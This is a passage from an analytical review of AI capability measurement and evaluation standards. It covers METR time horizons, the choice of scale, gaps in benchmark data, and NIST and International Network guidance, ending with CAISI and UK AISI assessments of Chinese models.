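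*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

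Open-ended work is difficult to measure in hours. People may disagree about whether an evaluation design is good, for example, and the task has no obvious end. More long programming tasks would extend the current scale, but they would not show whether a model can choose a good research question. Records of real research can help show this, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

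### Equal steps and equal progress

Lewis argues that none of these scales can show how fast AI is improving. On a thermometer, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal steps on a scale of AI capability represent equal improvements. Suppose three successive models score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on the same test. Progress appears to slow when measured in percentage points, with gains of 23 and then 15, but appears steady when measured in log-odds, where the two gains are almost equal.

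| Scale | First to second model | Second to third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per cent correct | +23 | +15 | Slowing |
| Log-odds | +1.0 | +1.0 | Steady |
| Odds | +1.7 | +4.6 | Accelerating |

Every row has the models in the same order, but the scores aren't enough to determine which row shows the true size of each step. Item response theory uses log-odds by assumption. Other curves can fit benchmark data about as well, although Lewis accepts that switching between the common ones would make little difference to the overall picture.

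Lewis objects that the time horizon, because it is measured in hours, exaggerates differences at the top of the scale. In his figures, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to hours, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An exponential rise in hours could then reflect steady progress in ability.

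A unit can be useful without measuring "true" capability. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model's progress from 5-hour to 12-hour tasks can matter to them whatever it implies about intelligence. Similarly, the ECI is useful if a model's value predicts its scores on benchmarks outside the index. Evaluators can test both claims but have to do so separately, because the time horizon comes from tidy software tasks and most jobs are messier.

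Some comparisons also stay the same however the scale is stretched. If a model reaches a level in June that the leader reached the previous October, it trails by eight months whether the scale uses percentages, log-odds or hours. Lewis's objection therefore applies less to CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones than to a claim that progress has doubled in speed, which depends on the choice of scale.

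Lewis also argues that the ECI and the time horizon may not independently confirm each other, though both show faster progress from 2024. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and long reasoning appeared around then, just as developers released models trained for such work. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's tasks change in a similar way, from very short software tasks to longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. Steady progress could then look faster on both scales as models moved on to the newer tests.

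Item response theory is supposed to correct for this by estimating each test's slope. The correction works only if every test's curve has the same basic shape, which is doubtful for such varied benchmarks. WeirdML shows no clear acceleration, which fits Lewis's explanation but also fits the view that reasoning models really improved faster at mathematics and programming. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Results from a different kind of test would help more than another index of the same benchmarks. One example is forecasting contests, where later events determine the answers.

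### Gaps in the record of progress

Scales also need enough shared data to connect their parts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public records and became an audit of why those records could not support the forecast. The audit covers 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 2026.

Forecasters often assume that capability grows with the computing power used in training, but only 7 of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Because these gaps result from company policy rather than chance, a curve fitted to the seven systems may not describe the others.

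Costa also compared METR's old and new sets of tasks, using seven models that had taken both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new tasks multiply every horizon by the same factor. At the measured slope, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old tasks has one about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. This is consistent with the fall in METR's doubling time from 109 to 89 days, a ratio of 1.22. Combining old and new results into one trend line without a correction would therefore show acceleration that comes partly from the change of tasks.

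The audit also found that 52 of its 71 quantitative results, or 73.2 per cent, came from METR. This probably overstates the concentration, because METR's results cover 26 systems, each with a 50 and an 80 per cent horizon from the same curve. If each system counts once, METR's share is 26 of 45, or 58 per cent, which is still a heavy reliance on one organisation's tasks. Costa chose the sample, so the percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole.

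Forecasters can reply that a rough trend is better than none, and Costa doesn't claim that forecasting is impossible. Evaluators can also strengthen the weak joins by running the same models on the old and new versions of a test. Costa estimates that 23 to 31 shared models would be enough to detect a 10 per cent departure from a slope of 1, if the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. The shared models should cover the whole range of ability, including old models, so evaluators need to run them before developers withdraw them.

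### Anchoring the scale to people

An index built from AI results has another weakness, which is that its reference models soon become outdated. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to use the world's population instead. The level of an item depends on the share p of all people who would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

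If the base B is 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, one that 3 per cent can solve is at level 1.5, and one that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. The proposal has 18 such scales for different abilities and kinds of knowledge, each with its own base so that levels are comparable across scales. "Human level" is then a position in a distribution of people, whereas many current claims compare a model with whichever students or online workers were available.

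Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with human results from sources such as the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a test item, the success rate in the original group and a description of that group, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the world's population. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after they leave school.

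To check the method, they had the language model predict the results of a test's full sample from those of one subgroup. The best versions made small errors and mostly kept the items in the right order. This is encouraging, but extrapolating from some of the 15-year-olds in a study to all of them is much easier than extrapolating to all living adults, many of whom have never taken such a test. The highest levels are also hard to calibrate, because a sample of a few thousand people provides almost no information about what one person in a million can do. With a base of 10, the scale ends just below level 10, at one person in about eight billion, so it cannot rank models that are better than everyone.

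An item's difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond suggest this, since the question writers' labels hardly predicted which questions models would find hard. Romero and colleagues answer that human and AI errors correlate when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. They add that many units began as conventions. The metre came from an imperfect estimate of the Earth's size and became useful because people agreed on it. This is a good defence of choosing a human reference, but laboratories would still have to agree on the extrapolated values, which might vary with the language model used.

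### Estimating ability from solved tasks

The transcripts of a saturated test may still contain useful information. One model may go straight to the answer to a problem, while another reaches it after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, UK AISI and other institutes, tests whether such differences predict ability on harder problems.

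They simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the previous half-year's models as references and called an item saturated if the three best references had all solved it. They then tried to estimate the ability of 16 newer models using only correct transcripts on the saturated items. To check the estimates, they used item response theory to measure the same models' ability on the remaining, harder items.

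The most accurate method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which shows more ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the previous generation, had a mean squared error about 5.3 times as large. Because these errors are squared, the typical errors differed by less, at about 0.5 units of ability for pairwise judging and 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat, and a forecast that assumed continued progress would have been a harder test. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

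Much of the information was in the models' written reasoning. Without it, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of the leading commercial models often withhold the full reasoning, which limits the method's use on those models, so the main experiments mostly used open-weight reasoning models.

The method was also unreliable when a new kind of model appeared. Judging with references from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods examined. Accurate estimates matter most during large advances, but an evaluator who relied on this method in early 2025 would have missed part of an unusually large one.

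Transcripts could therefore extend a scale for a while, but the reference models' abilities still have to come from a test that isn't saturated. An evaluator might use pairwise judging for routine releases and keep a small set of hard, unsaturated items to check the estimates each time. If a new model does much better on those items than expected from its transcripts, the evaluator should recalibrate the method before using it again.

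## Written guidance and formal standards for evaluation

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Lane (2026) uses the same definition in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST. Very little of the guidance on AI evaluation meets this definition yet. Most of it consists of drafts and voluntary advice from government institutes. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that policymakers nevertheless invoke AI evaluations as if they came from a deliberate, consensus-based process, when the companies that sell AI play a large part in designing them.

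### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

An evaluator would probably start with NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and the International Network still cited the draft in July. The document is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but NIST also expects it to help people who read the results, such as procurement officers.

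The draft divides evaluation into three stages. Evaluators define an objective and select benchmarks that meet it, then implement and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. NIST AI 800-3 covers the analysis in more depth, using mixed models.

NIST calls the practices preliminary. It asked commenters which were already best practice and which were only emerging, and when automated benchmarks are less useful than other methods. Such basic questions suggest there was little settled practice to write down. NIST plans guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and its November draft on uplift studies is one of them.

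### The International Network's guidance

The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's draft. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses, and it follows the order of their work.

Evaluators first decide why they are testing, for example to compare models or assess the risk of cyberattacks. They then define the construct, state what it excludes, and explain why the chosen tasks measure it. The purpose also determines the metric. In the Network's example of a hiring system, an employer may care most about recall (the share of suitable candidates that the system finds) or precision (the share of its shortlist that is suitable).

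| System | Shortlist | Suitable people on it | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 95 | 95% | 32% | 79% |
| B | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% | 95% |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 90% |

An employer who can't afford to miss good candidates should choose A, even though a program that rejects everyone is more accurate.

Evaluators then choose the tests. The Network assumes they will use existing benchmarks and asks them to inspect items by hand where possible. They should also record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. Other criteria include difficulty, saturation, contamination and cost.

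Evaluators should also consider whether others have published results on the same benchmark, since they can compare these with results from a new set-up to check it. This conflicts somewhat with the advice on contamination and saturation, because the benchmarks with the most published results tend to be older and public. Evaluators can use a well-known benchmark to check the set-up and a newer one to support the conclusion.

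The protocol covers everything from the wording of prompts to the scoring of answers, including elicitation. It should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, and stay within budget. The Network warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score, so they should decide deliberately whether to automate. It leaves open whether running a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice.

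Evaluators then write the code and give each version a three-part number. The first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. This lets readers trace a score to the version of the test that produced it. But the numbering doesn't reliably show how much a change will affect scores. For example, a grader might reject the correct answer "the coat costs £96" because it is looking for the letter B. Fixing this would change only the third part of the number, but it could raise scores by several points. Evaluators should rerun a few models on both versions before comparing scores from before and after such a fix.

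The Network recommends running small trials before the full test. It also recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of both the model and any AI grader, including the model version, hosting company, code version and settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, which means evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work on the model. Labels and preregistration make it harder to present a lucky trial run as the result.

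Debugging means checking the results for faults in the set-up. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs, and to sort the failures into categories. But reading mostly failures can bias the score. If a grader wrongly fails 4 per cent of items and wrongly passes another 4 per cent, the errors cancel out and the score is accurate. Correcting only the wrongful failures would then make it 4 points too high. Reading mostly failures can also miss runs that passed by cheating. The Network recommends using AI scanners to find these, but it would also be useful to read a random sample of successful transcripts.

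### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. It also excludes agents, uplift studies, open-world evaluations, attacks on a model's safeguards, assessments that need specialist expertise, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the same exclusions.

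The Network chose to cover automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, which is sensible for a first document. It refers readers to NIST's draft and to protocols from METR and others for agents, and to RAND for uplift studies. The lack of advice on interpreting results is harder to justify. An evaluator could follow every recommendation, find that a model scores 60 per cent on a hacking benchmark, and still not know whether that is a reason to delay the model's release.

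### Agreed practices and open questions

The guidance grew out of a shorter list that the Network published in February 2026. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the list followed a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight agreed practices:

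- Set clear objectives before testing.
- Be transparent, so that others can in principle repeat the test.
- Match the test conditions to the purpose.
- Check quality, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Strengthen validity, and include estimates of uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

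All of these are hard to object to, which probably helped ten governments agree within two months. The last has the clearest practical consequence, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The July guidance does not include a method for evaluators to test this.

The February list also contained five open questions. The July document did not fully answer any of them, but members discussed several in separate posts, which AISI summarises.

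| Open question in February | Position in July |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a risk model, a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | Optional. A threat model is one way to justify an indirect test. |
| What should evaluators with few resources prioritise? | Still open in the guidance. France's institute suggests starting from the decision at stake and running light tests first. |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada's institute favours openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous details and some test items. |
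| How flexible should report templates be? | No common template. Canada's institute wants templates to stay flexible. |
| How should evaluators test whole systems rather than models? | Singapore's institute offers advice. The Network plans further work on agents. |

For a small evaluator, the most useful advice may be the French recommendation to ask in advance which results would change the next step. If a company would release a model whether it scored 40 or 90 per cent on a benchmark, there is little reason to pay for the test.

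### What to report

*What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from ISED, the Canadian government department that hosts the country's AI safety institute. It proposes that every evaluation report give the purpose of the test and the context it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and other limits, and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also describe the dataset, including its age, because the right answer to a question such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" can change after the benchmark comes out.

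For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar record of the system, its environment, how the behaviour was elicited and the criteria for success. It also recommends recording the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. Readers need these assumptions to judge a safety claim.

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include confidence intervals, and notes that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. But overlap is an unreliable guide when both models answer the same questions. On a 100-question test, for example, the intervals for scores of 83 and 93 overlap. The higher-scoring model might have solved 12 questions that the other missed, and missed only 2 that the other solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about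 1.3 per cent of the time. Reports should therefore include item-level results, or at least a paired comparison.

ISED also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, methods of attacking safeguards, and test items that could leak into training data. Evaluators can share more with trusted government bodies than with the public, and may need to show developers the weaknesses they found. When a dataset must stay secret, they can still publish how they built and checked it, perhaps with a few harmless examples.

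A secret portion of a public benchmark can also reveal contamination, if a model does worse on it than on the published items. ISED does not specify how much to hold back, but one consideration is statistical precision. With 500 equally hard items and a model that scores about 80 per cent, holding back 100 would reveal only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more. Holding back 250, the most precise split, would lower this to about 7, so a benchmark of that size cannot detect small leaks.

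### Evaluations that organisations design themselves

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The system goes through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" that relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST announced the draft, numbered AI 200-2, on 7 August and took comments until 6 October.

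The framework covers many kinds of AI, including agents, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes could use it to measure dangerous omissions and the time doctors spend on corrections. The hospital would probably learn more from this than from a general benchmark. But if a second hospital defined an omission differently, the two could not compare their results. The framework may improve construct validity for each user, but it does little to make their results comparable.

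### European rules and international standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, help researchers agree on what the state of the art is. It adds that the attempt might expose gaps, such as the lack of an agreed test in a field like biosecurity.

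The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, gives developers more detail. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter sets requirements for internal validity (the result reflects the ability under test), external validity (the result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility.

These requirements describe a good result without prescribing a method, so they can still apply when the tests change. But they are hard to enforce without numbers. If a developer reports 70 per cent and an outside laboratory gets 64, somebody has to decide whether the laboratory has reproduced the result. The requirements can also conflict. For example, using live websites makes a test more realistic but harder to repeat. The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel whose tasks include setting methods for risk assessment, according to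 the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The panel could help to answer such questions.

Formal standards have not filled the gap. The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Lane cites NIST's finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects concerned measurement, and that none addressed how to measure the effects of deployed systems on society. One of the measurement projects, ISO/IEC TS 4213 of 2022, specifies how to assess classification, or sorting things into categories. It would suit a spam filter but is of limited use for a model that spends a day writing software. Another project, on verifying and validating AI systems, is still under way.

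SC 42 also has a standard for AI terminology, and evaluators would benefit from a similar one. The Network's term "capability elicitation" means the same as "performance optimisation" in NIST's draft. The Network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests, but acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Agreeing on these terms would make reports easier to compare.

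In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The Commission's original 2023 request covered high-risk systems, such as hiring software, not the testing of general-purpose models.

### Agreement among experts

A group called Evals-Consensus developed its guidance through a public consultation and the Delphi method, according to the AI Evaluation Digest. In the Delphi method, experts typically answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others'. The guidance, published by June 2026, recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support.

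David Manheim, the project's head of methodology, discusses the failures that prompted it, including unclear reports, training for the test and saturation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. Reuel and colleagues used a systematic review of evaluation practice as input to a Delphi study on evaluation standards, very probably the same one. They warn that the review involved subjective judgement and may give too little weight to new or marginal views because it relied on highly cited work.

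A Delphi study can show which practices experts accept, but not whether those practices make scores more accurate. Experts also agree more easily on practices that burden nobody much. Developers, independent evaluators and regulators can all endorse error bars. They have more reason to disagree about publishing every item-level result, which helps outsiders check a claim but may expose a developer's weaknesses or an evaluator's secret test questions. Broad support for a set of practices is therefore most informative when it includes people whom those practices would burden.

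### Slow documents and fast tests

The documents have appeared quickly by the usual pace of standards work, but the tests have changed just as fast.

| Document or test | Start | Later point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's agreed practices | Meeting in December 2025 | List in February 2026 | 2 months |
| Network's guidance | The same meeting | Publication in July 2026 | 7 months |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Order to CAISI to develop guidelines, June 2025 | Draft in January 2026 | 8 months |
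| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Below 10% in early 2026 | 98% in September 2026 | About 8 months |

The documents' starting dates are approximate, since some drafting may have begun earlier. Even so, FrontierMath's hardest level went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in about the time it took to produce a draft. A document that named particular benchmarks would have quickly become outdated. For example, one from 2025 might well have specified SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026.

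General evaluation procedures stay useful longer than specific benchmarks. An instruction to check for saturation, for example, will still be useful after every current benchmark has fallen out of use. The pace of change is therefore a strong reason to keep lists of tests out of documents that are slow to revise, but a weaker reason to delay writing about method.

### Why two laboratories can comply and still disagree

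Nearly all of this guidance advises evaluators to choose their methods carefully and record their choices, but it rarely specifies which method to use. For example, one laboratory may count an item as solved after one success in five tries, while another averages the five results, and both comply with the Network's guidance if they explain why.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, Hugging Face researchers found conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model and, after a lengthy investigation, traced the conflict to different test harnesses. Better records would have shortened that investigation but would not have made the two scores agree.

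A simple calculation shows what fixing the choices could achieve. Assume that laboratories choose independently, and that a score typically moves by 5 points with the choice of harness, 3 with the prompt, 2 with the grader and 2.5 by chance. The typical difference between two laboratories' scores for the same model is then

√2 × √(5² + 3² + 2² + 2.5²) ≈ 9.4 points

| What the document fixes | Typical difference between laboratories |
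|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4 points |
| Harness | 6.2 points |
| Harness and prompt | 4.5 points |
| Harness, prompt and grader | 3.5 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a standard should begin with the choice that affects scores most, and that two laboratories can still differ by a few points when they do everything the same way.

However, laboratories can agree on a score that is wrong. If the fixed harness understates a model's ability by 15 points, they will all report nearly the same incorrect number. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this problem with its original harness. ARC Prize could add a second harness within months because it controls its own test. If an international standard had specified the first harness, changing it would have required a new round of consensus. ISED also warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming and limit innovation.

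A reasonable compromise is to divide the requirements between a formal document and a short technical annex. The formal document, which would change slowly, could require both a reference run under fixed conditions and the evaluator's own best attempt, and state what to report about each. The annex could specify the harness, prompts, grader and budget for the reference run, and expire after perhaps six months. Two laboratories could then compare their reference runs directly, and their best attempts would show how much ability the reference runs miss. Somebody would have to maintain the annex and rerun old models whenever it changed.

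### How to tell whether a standard works

Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Organisations often treat publishing a standard as the goal. Lane proposes that they set out in advance how inputs such as experts' time will lead to a written document, then to outcomes such as adoption, and finally to goals such as trustworthy systems. The report applies this approach to matching records about the same person across databases, and the same logic applies to capability tests.

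Adoption is the first outcome to check. Download counts and citations are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence because a laboratory can cite a document without following it. Lane also suggests checking whether published work is consistent with the standard. For the Network's guidance, a researcher could count how many evaluation reports give the model version, the settings and a confidence interval. If few do, the researcher would need to find out why, because better publicity would help if evaluators had never heard of the document, but not if it was too complex or had arrived after the technology changed.

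To measure the effect, an evaluator also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Imagine that the scores of laboratories that adopt a standard used to differ by 12 points for the same model, and now differ by 7. Among laboratories that did not adopt it, the difference fell from 11 to 9, perhaps because everyone's software improved. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

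(7 − 12) − (9 − 11) = −3 points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the standard's effect at 5 points. Even the estimate of 3 points could be too high, because adoption is voluntary. Careful laboratories are more likely to adopt a standard, and they might have improved faster without it.

Random assignment would remove that problem. Lane notes that randomised trials can be very expensive, but one for evaluation guidance might be fairly cheap, since it could last weeks and use a single model. Twenty laboratories could test the same model for the same purpose, with ten chosen at random to follow the guidance. A trial of this size would detect only large differences, because the spread of scores in one group would have to be about twice that in the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial should also record the cost of the work, because a standard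 that improves agreement but prices out small evaluators would leave fewer laboratories to check one another.

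## Government test programmes and comparisons between laboratories

Several governments now test AI models themselves, as well as writing guidance for others. A public laboratory has advantages that a company or university may lack. It can keep test data secret for years because it has no product to train on them. Competitors who would never give their models to each other may give them to a neutral operator. A public laboratory can also employ people with security clearance, who know which steps in building a weapon are hard to learn from public sources. Governments can get rival laboratories to compare methods. With steady funding, a public body can repeat a test for long enough to show a trend, which few research groups manage.

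### Blind tests of face recognition and text retrieval

NIST has tested simpler kinds of AI for decades. For its face-recognition tests, developers hand over finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see. In 2018 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST reported results on more than 26 million photographs. The best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2 per cent of searches, down from about 4 per cent in 2014.

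Tests of face recognition are much easier to standardise than tests of a language model's abilities. Whether two photographs show the same person is a fact that doesn't depend on the test. Every program takes a photograph and returns a list of candidates, so there are no prompts, tools or budgets to disagree about, and the software doesn't change once NIST has it. Near-perfect scores are also less of a problem, because there are millions of photographs to test with. With a million searches, the standard error of a 0.2 per cent failure rate is about 0.004 percentage points.

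NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, is a closer parallel, because people can disagree about whether a document is relevant to a search. NIST collects the top results from the competing systems and has assessors judge them. Ellen Voorhees of NIST found that assessors often disagreed about individual documents, but that the ranking of the systems hardly depended on whose judgments were used. Testers of language models may also find it easier to agree on how models rank than on their exact scores.

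### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) published its plan for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task for models to perform on it. A model provider submits a model that works with NIST's interface. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, in a closed environment, and scores them all with the same metric. It then publishes the results under each model's name, with a measure of uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is not secret but that staff may not share freely.

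NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. In the first, the model estimates the probability that a chart of electrical measurements shows one, two or no quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons). In the second, it decides whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of a small region of the genome. In the third, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, under the name "Example Model 1".

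| Test | Trials | Metric (lower is better) | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 | 0.031 to 0.104 |

The genome score is worse than guessing. The metric gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. If it is the average of the two rates, a coin toss would score 0.5, and reversing every answer would lower the model's score to about 0.44. The quantum dot score is harder to interpret because NIST may either average the squared errors over the three states or add them up. A program that always gave each state a probability of one third would score 0.22 if the errors are averaged and 0.67 if they are added. The example model did worse than that program in the first case and much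 better in the second. Publishing the scores of a few such simple programs next to the models' would make the results much easier to interpret.

Like the face-recognition tests, AITE uses narrow tasks with answers that experts can label. This makes the scores comparable, but NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. Keeping the data secret also depends on the data providers, who presumably still have copies of their own datasets. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but it will accept only a "very limited number" of models and tests in the first of four phases. It has set no dates for the later phases.

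### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tests the leading general-purpose models. In April 2026, it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months.

CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for configuration errors, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For agent tests, it used a simple harness from UK AISI's Inspect software, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It limited each attempt to 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and one million on the other two agent tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

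The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that DeepSeek's figures suggested it could match.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
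| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | −17 |

V4 Pro leads by an average of 0.7 points on the first six tests but trails by almost 16 on the last three. PortBench, in which a model translates a program into another programming language, and this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public. The gap may therefore have arisen because DeepSeek trained, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public tests. But V4 Pro could also be worse at the kinds of task in the last three tests, and the three mathematics tests are too close to saturation to show much difference between two strong models.

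To put the models on one scale, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory, in which every item has the same slope. It fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five domains, and expressed ability in points like those of a chess rating:

ratio of the odds of success = 10^(difference in points / 400)

V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found V4 Pro's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

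The interval around V4 Pro's score is plus or minus 28 points, which is about half a month of progress if the American frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since it accounts for much of the difference between a two-month and an eight-month lag. How the benchmarks are weighted also matters. If ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, is also the only one among the 16, it counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together.

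Some of CAISI's other choices are open to criticism. It used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned two months earlier, and it acknowledges that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and budgets. It estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. Its check against DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score could reveal a badly configured model but not a poor agent harness, which matters because V4 Pro did especially badly on two of the agent tests. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. But CAISI disclosed most of the settings that readers need to make these criticisms, which is more than many developers do.

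### Later evaluations and a check from Britain

CAISI's next assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026) judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. How far one country's models lag behind another's can therefore vary by field, which a single overall figure doesn't show.

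UK AISI's *Blog* reports that, on hacking alone, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 falls within that range. This agreement is encouraging because both institutes ran their own tests, but their estimates could still differ by as much as three months.

The two institutes then jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

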